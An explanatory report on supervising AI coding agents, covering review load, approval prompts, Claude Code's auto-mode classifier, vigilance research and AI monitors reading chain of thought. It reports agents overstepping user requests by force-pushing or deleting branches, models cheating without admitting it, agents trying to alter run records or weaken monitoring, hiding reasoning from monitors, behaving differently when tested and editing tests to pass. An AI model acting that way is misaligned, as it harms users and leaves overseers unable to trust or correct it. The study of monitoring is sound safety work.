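Faster review is worth a lot of money. Chen and Stratton's model predicts that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as much as coding, the predicted rise is 341.4%. These forecasts depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Woodruff worries that managers will respond to such numbers by weakening review, because approving changes without reading them shortens the average approval time just as better review would.

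AI reviewers are a common response, but it isn't clear that they have reduced people's load. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people and found that those who used AI more for review did not report less difficulty with the volume of reviews. The tools may still help, since people with too much to review may be the most likely to adopt them.

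Hiring more reviewers is slow because they first have to learn the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms assigned reviewers at random. Demirer suggested to Eastwood that organisations shrink their teams and move people to later stages of production. These changes could conflict, because a smaller team has fewer people who know each part of the code.

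**Smaller changes** are easier to understand and undo. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that pull requests at Salesforce regularly grew beyond 20 files and 1,000 lines after developers began using AI. The author of such a change, or the supervisor, has to divide it into parts that make sense separately.

Splitting changes helps reviewers only if it adds little work. Suppose the reviewer with 9 arrivals a day receives each change as two halves, submitted at separate times. The mean time to get through the queue falls from a third of a day to a sixth if each half takes 20 minutes to review, but rises to five sixths of a day if each half takes 25 minutes because the reviewer has to recall the context twice.

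**Limits on submissions** shift the burden from reviewers to the people who want their changes merged. This matters most in open-source projects, where a stranger with an agent can produce in minutes what takes a volunteer most of an hour to review. Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers at companies used to decide which ideas were worth building before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. In his view, that check is gone and review is the only one left.

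A crude limit delays an urgent repair as much as a trivial one, and contributors may respond by packing more into each pull request. If a team accepts 9 changes a day while its agents produce 13, the other 4 wait with their authors and go out of date as the project changes. Limiting how many tasks agents start would be better. Woodruff proposes generating half as much code, capping the size of each change, and having authors review generated code before asking anyone else to. Customers then wait longer for some features and never get others.

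**Triage by risk** reserves people's attention for the changes that could do the most harm. On the Claude Code team, a classifier decides whether a pull request needs zero, one or two human approvals, and changes to some parts of the code always need at least one. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, as long as reverts and incidents do not increase. The right threshold depends on the project. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that a developer working alone with no users has a different problem from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application.

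Triage usually saves less time than you would expect from the number of skipped reviews, because low-risk changes tend to be quick to read. The reviewer with 13 arrivals a day needs 520 minutes to review them all. If 4 of those changes can go through unread but would have taken only 10 minutes each, the other 9 still take 480 minutes, which is a full eight-hour day. To save more time, the team has to let through changes that are harder to judge. When the classifier wrongly marks one as safe, the consequences fall on users and on-call engineers, who had no part in the decision to skip the review.

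**Reviewing specifications instead of code** is the most far-reaching option. A person reads the brief, the plan and the acceptance criteria, and relies on tests to establish that the code meets them. A page of requirements is much quicker to read than 1,000 lines of code. But whoever writes the specification has to anticipate far more, because tests based on it will miss anything it omits, such as the refund notes in the invoice example.

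Unreviewed code also makes repairs harder, because the people who later have to fix it may be the first to read it. Osmani, Lunt and Wang note that review is meant to spread knowledge of the code across a team as well as to find faults. A team that stops reading code saves time now but will have fewer people who know the code well enough to review a risky change later.

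## Approving each action before it runs

An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it, so the person can stop a deletion that reviewing the agent's pull request afterwards could not undo. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Claude Code's Manual mode the agent can read the project's files freely but stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. For the branch clean-up, the prompt would show the delete command, and the user could allow it, refuse it, or tell the program to stop asking about commands of that kind.

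Approval prompts suit irreversible actions because nothing happens until the person answers. A bad edit to a source file can usually be undone from the project's history. An email to every customer can't be unsent, so it is worth taking a minute to read it first. Waiting for an answer removes the problem of speed, but scale is still a problem, and so is opacity, because a command may show little of what it will do.

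### What approval rates can show

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Anthropic suggests that many people click through prompts by reflex.

The 97% alone doesn't establish that, because most requests are for harmless things such as running tests. If 1 request in 100 is bad, a supervisor who reads every request and makes no mistakes will approve 99%, while a user who refuses 3 in every 100 at random will approve 97%, including 97% of the bad ones. Plans are also hard to compare with single commands, because they contain more to disagree with. A Claude Code user who turns down a plan chooses "No, keep planning" and tells the agent what to change, so many rejections may be part of drafting.

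By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover every command that starts a Python or Node program, which lets the agent run almost anything. About 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

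In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were hardly more careful when approving its actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading the code doesn't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command that leaks a password may leave no trace in the code.

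Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The percentages are rough because the sample was not representative and the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the submissions, mostly for being completed implausibly fast.

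### One dangerous command among the prompts

Measuring whether people read permission prompts requires knowing which prompts they should refuse. For the experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

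The testers refused 143 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were blocked by both, by only one, or by neither.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
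| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding a person as a second check would have stopped few additional dangerous commands. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier let through, about 5%, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

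Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall, though part of it reflects differences between testers if those who clicked fastest also saw the most prompts.

The experiment is good evidence that people can approve a plainly dangerous command without noticing it, but weaker evidence of how often developers do so on their own projects. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer who sees the name of the company's customer database in a command might look twice, though one who has been clicking "allow" for months might not. The 13.6% probably understates how careful people are with their own work, but nobody has measured by how much.

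Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The study compares only miss rates, so it doesn't show how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through.

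People did much better in a different setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to allow or refuse each of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The group blocked about 60% of these and allowed 94% of the actions the task required, so its miss rate was about 40% and its false alarm rate about 6%.

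Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. People should have refused more than a third of the requests, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones. Some unrequested actions were also easy to excuse. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only about one in five let it post about the trip.

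### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. On the severity scale, 0 meant something reversible and local, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

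Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under the classifier. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested.

Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects with real consequences, but they were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Developers may switch to manual approval before working on a live system, and those sessions would be more dangerous under any method of supervision. People who leave the classifier on may also differ in experience or type of work.

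The comparison also counts only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure the rate of harm across all sessions. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in the other. If 6.3% and 2.4% of those flagged sessions were harmful, there would be about 6 harmful sessions in manual mode and 7 in the other, so manual approval would look slightly safer. The comparison fits the experiment's result, but it can't show that switching modes would halve a given developer's risk.

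### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists and engineers knew long before AI agents that people are poor at checking a system that is nearly always right. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators who monitor automated factories and power plants. Citing experiments on sustained attention, she concluded that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. One traditional remedy was to make operators log readings, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approval prompts have the same weakness, because people can click "approve" without checking the action.

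Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking operators to check the decisions of an automatic system that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. She called this "an impossible task", partly because the computer decides faster and takes more into account. An approval prompt solves the speed problem, since the agent waits. But the agent may have proposed a command after reading 40 files that the person approving it has not read.

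People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are looking hard. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review research on tasks such as finding weapons in X-rays of luggage. When experimenters make the targets rarer and change nothing else, miss rates can rise from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Professional baggage screeners and radiologists show a similar pattern.

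The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell a target from a harmless item from how much evidence they want before they report one. The theory calculates both from the hit rate *H* (the share of targets people catch) and the false alarm rate *F*:

sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*), and criterion *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of bad commands and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. That gives a sensitivity of about 2.6 and a criterion of 0. If bad commands become rare and the reviewer starts to demand more evidence, the criterion might rise to 0.9. With the same sensitivity, the reviewer could still tell bad commands from harmless ones as well as before, but would now catch only 65% of the bad ones and flag about 1.5% of the harmless ones.

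In most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues describe, the effect was stronger when people were told after each answer whether it was right, because the feedback taught them how rare the targets were. Developers probably learn the same lesson from prompts, because each time they approve a command and nothing goes wrong, the next request seems a little safer.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Its 60 participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T appeared in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare.

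The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people demand too much evidence, reminding them of the harm a miss would do might help. If their minds wander, they need fewer prompts or more breaks. Spotting a T is much simpler than working out what a command will do, so the explanations may not fully apply to approving commands.

Most attempts to fix the problem have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports tests of seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. The equivalent for agents would be planting fake dangerous commands among the real requests. Bainbridge warned against staging failures in this way because operators would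 stop trusting the system.

Automation bias adds to these difficulties. An approval prompt is in effect a recommendation, because the agent has already chosen the command, and a person who has found the agent right many times has some reason to agree. Wu and colleagues also cite research showing that people pay less attention to a warning each time it is repeated, and that they monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other work. Developers usually are busy with other work when a prompt arrives.

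### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive person may not have enough information to judge a request. The most common prompt in current products shows only a one-line command, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the kind that gives users the least information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out.

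The same command can be safe in one project and destructive in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", which is meant to delete a project's temporary build files and then rebuild it. What "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project. In one of their two projects it removes only the build folder, and in the other it removes the source code and the project's history. A person or classifier that sees only the command cannot tell which files it will delete.

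A system called Caper takes a snapshot before running each command in an isolated environment. It records the files the command changed, the connections it attempted and any secrets it read, then passes a short report to an AI approver. Caper keeps the changes if the approver allows the command and restores the snapshot if not. In a test on 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% under each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. One of the six was Claude Code's auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result doesn't measure the product as Anthropic sells it.

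Caper cannot roll back effects that leave the environment, such as a sent email, so it cuts off the network during trial runs and reports attempted connections instead. Reports of a command's effects might also help people make better approval decisions, but the researchers tested them only on an AI approver.

### How a classifier decides

In auto mode, a classifier replaces the person answering approval prompts. Anthropic described the design in March 2026, and auto mode has since become the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan.

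Claude Code handles most actions before they reach the classifier. It first applies the user's own rules for what to allow, refuse or ask about, but suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any code. It then lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project, except for certain protected ones, because developers can inspect and undo edits later. The classifier judges the rest, including most shell commands, requests to websites, and changes to files outside the project.

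The check works in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second stage examines the action again only if the first blocks it, and reasons step by step before deciding. Most harmless actions therefore pass with little delay.

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the oversteps. The two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions but missed 17% of the oversteps, because the second stage also released some actions that the first had rightly blocked.

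The 17% is about 9 of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 17% also can't be compared directly with the 11% of commands the classifier missed in the August experiment, which tested a later version on plainly dangerous commands.

Even with a 0.4% false alarm rate, the classifier blocks more harmless actions than bad ones when bad actions are rare. If an agent took 10,000 harmless actions and 10 bad ones, the classifier would block about 40 of the harmless actions and 8 of the bad ones.

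To spare users these false alarms, Claude Code sends each refusal to the agent, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of trying to bypass the block. If the classifier was wrong, the agent usually needs only one more attempt. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run, nobody is available to ask, so according to the current documentation, the refused action doesn't run and the agent continues working.

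### Why the classifier ignores the agent's explanations

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not what the agent writes about those commands. An agent trying to finish a task can produce persuasive reasons, such as a claim that the user has already agreed, which might mislead the classifier if it read them. The classifier also doesn't see the results of most commands or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions.

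When Anthropic tested alternatives, a classifier that was also given the agent's messages and the tool results did worse on cases where the agent overstepped. One that was given only the commands missed the fewest of these cases, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Leaving out this information makes some actions harder to judge. Suppose the agent cancels a job by its identification number, which it found by searching a list. The classifier receives the number but not the list, so it can't determine whether the agent found the right job or made the number up. Later versions restore a little context. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks what unsaved work there is and gives the classifier the result.

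### Consent that does not stretch far enough

Anthropic examined the March version's misses and found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. In other cases, the classifier treated permission for one action as permission for the next.

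Human juniors make this mistake too, and the line is often unclear. If the classifier required explicit permission for everything, it would block many actions that users obviously wanted. As of March, Anthropic had not found a change to the instructions that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good.

The current documentation sets a stricter standard for dangerous actions. To allow a force-push, the user must name the branch, and the permission normally covers one action. Users can also state limits, such as "don't push", and the classifier blocks matching actions until they lift the limit. But the classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation, so it can lose one when the program shortens a long conversation to save space, which makes a written rule in the settings safer.

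Auto mode can miss most unsafe actions when requests are vague. In an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete old files. Many were deliberately vague, and the things the agent was allowed to touch closely resembled things it was not. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%), partly because agents sometimes edited a project file directly instead of running a command, and such edits skip the classifier. The classifier also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did examine and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

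Anthropic had given "clean up old branches" as an example of a request where the classifier would block the agent's deletion. In tests by Ji and colleagues, 17 of 22 unsafe actions on branches went through. The researchers say their results are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they built the test to be hard, and it used the classifier version available in spring 2026. Still, a low miss rate in everyday use gives little protection to a supervisor whose requests are often vague.

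### Which prompts to keep

Anthropic does not recommend relying on the classifier for everything. In March it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and it still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the 13.6% result only if people read those few requests more carefully than the testers read theirs.

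Asking less often is one way to encourage reviewers to read each request. Claude Code users can leave auto mode on and write rules that still require approval for particular commands, such as anything that changes the shared server. A person who sees three requests a day, all of them serious, has more reason to read them than one who sees 200.

However, fewer prompts may not be enough to make people review them better. In another group in Yan's study, a model approved eight harmless actions and left people with ten, seven of which they should have refused. They blocked about 54% of the seven, no better than the people who answered all 18 prompts. The sessions may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

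A third group set rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt. Setting the rules may have made people feel that anything reaching them was already under control, but the study did not test this. Also, not everyone in the third group was randomly assigned.

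The content of the remaining prompts therefore matters as well as their number. A supervisor could judge the branch deletion much more easily if the prompt listed each branch with its owner and last change, and warned that the branches are on the shared server, instead of showing a command with a name pattern.

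## Monitoring agents while they work

Monitoring means following one or more runs in progress, with the power to stop them. The agent doesn't wait for permission, so nobody has to answer hundreds of prompts, but the work continues even if nobody is looking. The supervisor therefore has to keep up with the agents, a problem that review and approval avoid by making the agent or its work wait. A supervisor with six agents that each take an action every ten seconds has 36 actions a minute to follow.

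### What to watch

Agent products already show supervisors a lot during a run. Passi and Singh mention previews of the plan, panes that update as the plan changes, and views of the messages and documents the model is using. Many products also show a scrolling log of tool calls, which is easy to build but doesn't help much when an agent gets a wrong fact from a tool and keeps using it. Suppose the agent fixing the online shop's invoices looks up the time in Auckland, finds a page that gives the winter offset of 12 hours, and uses it for orders in March. The log would show a normal-looking search, page and edit. To catch the mistake, the supervisor would have to know that the offset in March is 13 hours and notice the wrong number before it scrolled away.

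A full log is harder to use during a run than afterwards because the reader must get through the same amount of text by a deadline. Passi and Singh therefore recommend "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", which means showing the few cues that would reveal a serious failure while there is still time to act.

In the fruit fly laboratory's leg-movement task, for example, the agent has to decide when a leg is on the ground. It converts the tracked leg-tip positions into speeds, smooths the jagged signal, and compares the result with a cutoff. Ryo first checks the two-second plot of the left and right legs. If the two lines don't alternate, an early step has gone wrong, and there is no point in letting the agent go on to the labels. Another plot shows the smoothed speed, the cutoff and the periods when the fly was walking, since the labels mean nothing while it is grooming or standing still.

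These plots let Ryo check several steps at a glance, but they would not reveal labels that are one frame off. At 100 frames a second, a one-frame shift would move a line by half a percent of the width of a two-second plot. The laboratory also examined its agents' work after the runs, so the case illustrates what a live display could contain but doesn't show that people would catch more errors with one.

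For the invoice job, a useful cue might be a list of changed files that updates as the agent works. The supervisor could see the shared date routine appear on it and ask why. The supervisor couldn't use the list to spot a wrong offset in a file the agent was supposed to edit.

### When interrupting helps

Interrupting an agent is most useful when an early mistake would spoil the work that follows. A supervisor who notices the edit to the date routine and stops a 20-minute run in its third minute saves up to 17 minutes of misdirected work and some of the review afterwards. Interrupting is little use against a single fast action, such as the command that deletes the shared branches.

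People also interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to sort 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. These stops mean the supervisor doesn't have to watch for every point of doubt, though Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The agent also has no reason to ask when it has misread the goal but is confident in its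 reading.

Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to write two briefs for a long project, one for a colleague and one for an AI system. One participant, who assumed that the AI would "just steamroll right ahead", required it to report daily on what it had found and where it was stuck, and to get in touch at once if uncertain. The researchers suggest that agents check in when they reach a milestone or an ambiguity. Nobody carried out the briefs, so the study records what people want from check-ins but not how many errors check-ins would catch.

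### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, also compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

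Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more critical, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

Neither number is enough to tell whether supervision improved, because the study didn't measure how many turns were going wrong or what share of those users stopped in time. Most turns may need no correction, in which case leaving them alone is sensible. More interruptions don't prove closer attention either. If 32% of interruptions supply context or corrections at every level of experience, such interruptions rose from 1.6 to 2.9 per 100 turns. The 9% average could even come from half the users interrupting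 18% of turns and the other half never looking.

Some of the difference may also arise because heavy users worked differently from the start. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that Claude Code's settings at the time steered beginners towards approving each action. It also expects the shift to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

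Other figures in the study suggest that people are less involved when agents work on more complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes counted a person as involved when no one was.

On balance, the study shows that people switch from approving actions to monitoring agents as they gain experience. They may not lose much by giving up approval prompts, since testers in Anthropic's later experiment approved 86% of plainly dangerous commands. Whether supervision improves depends on how many of them actually watch their agents.

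### A second model as the monitor

A person can follow one run, or perhaps a few, so organisations that run thousands of agents increasingly use another AI model to monitor them. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), it is typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Some monitors read only the actions, some only the reasoning, and some both, according to the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

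A monitor can consider a whole run, unlike a classifier that decides on single actions. An agent might open a configuration file at step 12 and log in to a server at step 40. Each step could look ordinary, but a monitor that has read both can check whether the agent used a password from the file. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring can detect. A detection can trigger an automatic safeguard or human review.

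In a simple design, the monitor scores each run, say from 0 to 100, for how likely it is that the agent exceeded its instructions. A score above a threshold triggers an alert.

A monitor's false alarm rate means little unless one knows whether it applies to whole runs or single actions. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, and a harmless run contains 200 actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. To flag no more than 0.5% of such runs, the monitor could flag only about 1 harmless action in 40,000.

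OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond, aiming to intervene before an incident escalates. Activation probes are small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They require little extra computation because the model computes those numbers anyway, so a company can run them on everything and save the slower, more compute-intensive checks for suspicious cases.

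Anthropic and Google DeepMind have systems with the same basic design, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, part of a series of research summaries. In both, a probe examines all the traffic and passes suspicious cases to a language model. The systems look for people misusing a model, for instance to develop weapons, so their results don't show how well probes detect an agent that misbehaves on its own.

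A company also has to find out what its monitors miss, because missed incidents produce no alerts. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and invites attempts to defeat it. Recorded incidents are an easy test in one respect, because someone already noticed them. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports gaps that outside testers found during three weeks of work with deep access to the company's system.

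### The arithmetic of alerts

Even a good monitor can leave people with many false alerts to read. Suppose 10 of 100,000 runs are bad, and the monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. People would then have to read about 509 alerts, of which 9 (fewer than 2%) are correct.

This is much less work than reading 100,000 runs, but if each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, 509 alerts take about 85 hours. An organisation whose agents complete 100,000 runs a day would need 11 people investigating alerts full time. For half the alerts to be correct, the monitor would have to flag fewer than 1 harmless run in 11,000.

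The share of alerts that are correct falls as agents improve. If only 1 of 100,000 runs is bad, the same monitor still raises about 500 alerts, and at most one is correct. A reviewer reading them is then as likely to miss a rare danger as a developer answering approval prompts is.

Layered monitoring gives people fewer alerts to investigate but misses more bad runs. Suppose a slower, more careful model examines the 509 alerts, confirms 90% of the bad runs and dismisses 95% of the false alarms. People then receive about 33 alerts, of which 8 are correct, and can investigate them in under six hours. The overall miss rate rises from 10% to 19%, because both models must now flag a bad run before it reaches a person. The reduction in alerts may also be smaller in practice, because a harmless run that looked suspicious to the first model may look suspicious to the second for the same reason.

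### How far the written reasoning can be trusted

Monitors often read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. This text can reveal what the agent intends to do before it acts. If the invoice agent writes that it can't make a test pass and will change the expected date instead, a monitor has a clear warning before the edit. Without the reasoning, the same edit might look like a legitimate update to the test.

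*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, recommends investing in this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it may be fragile. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI similarly report that reading chains of thought has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour, but that larger systems or changes in training methods or data could undermine it.

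If developers train a model to avoid whatever its monitor flags, the model may keep the behaviour and learn to leave the revealing words out of its reasoning. OpenAI's account of its system therefore includes a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to conceal or evade.

AISI has measured how much models can do without writing down their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take an estimated 6 minutes. It's unclear how solving such problems compares with planning to hide a failed test. But as models need to write less in order to think, monitors can rely less on the text to reveal their reasoning.

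AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to omit content, the test doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use.

AISI's work on cheating, where a model reaches its goal by unintended or unauthorised means, comes closer to that question. Every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it. The models often did not reason about the cheating in their chain of thought, and did not reliably admit it when asked. A supervisor who finds no mention of a shortcut in an agent's reasoning therefore can't conclude that the agent took none.

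How much this matters depends on what else the monitor can see. If an agent deletes shared branches, the monitor can see that in the commands, whatever the agent wrote beforehand. But an agent that chooses to test only the easy cases appears to be doing ordinary work, and its reasoning may be the only sign that it knew about the hard ones. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports from recent research that monitoring is weakest in cases like the second.

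The developers' own results agree with AISI's. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had sometimes tried to alter records of their own runs or weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, which supports reading it.

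Commentators disagree about how serious the decline is. *Astra is hard to monitor* accuses OpenAI of playing it down. It also quotes the company's position that the main protection against harm is the model's underlying alignment (how far its aims match what its developers intend), for which "there is no substitute". On that view, monitoring mainly helps people understand how models misbehave, so a weaker monitor means a loss of information more than a loss of control. That loss still matters to a supervisor who cannot assess a model's alignment and relies on the monitor for that information.

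In May 2026, AISI published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew partly on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could degrade. By December, Taylor and colleagues had found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

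### Agents that suspect a test

A junior colleague may work more carefully when the boss is nearby, and AISI found that models also sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. In 96% of episodes in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching.

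A model that considers whether it is being tested may not behave any better as a result, but the possibility makes good test results harder to interpret. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 1 of 1,000 test runs. If it is more careful when it suspects a test, the rate in real work could be higher, and the test alone can't show by how much. Similarly, a monitor that catches 90% of bad runs in a simulation may catch fewer in real work, where the agent may write different reasoning or misbehave in ways the simulation didn't include.

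This is a reason to monitor real work even after extensive testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. But in real work nobody knows in advance which runs are bad, so it takes much longer to find out how many the monitor misses.

### From an action to a response

A correct alert is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. If nobody reads the record of a run for weeks, it can't help anyone stop the run, even if it contains all the information needed for monitoring. By then, a company can only tell the people affected and keep the problem from happening again.

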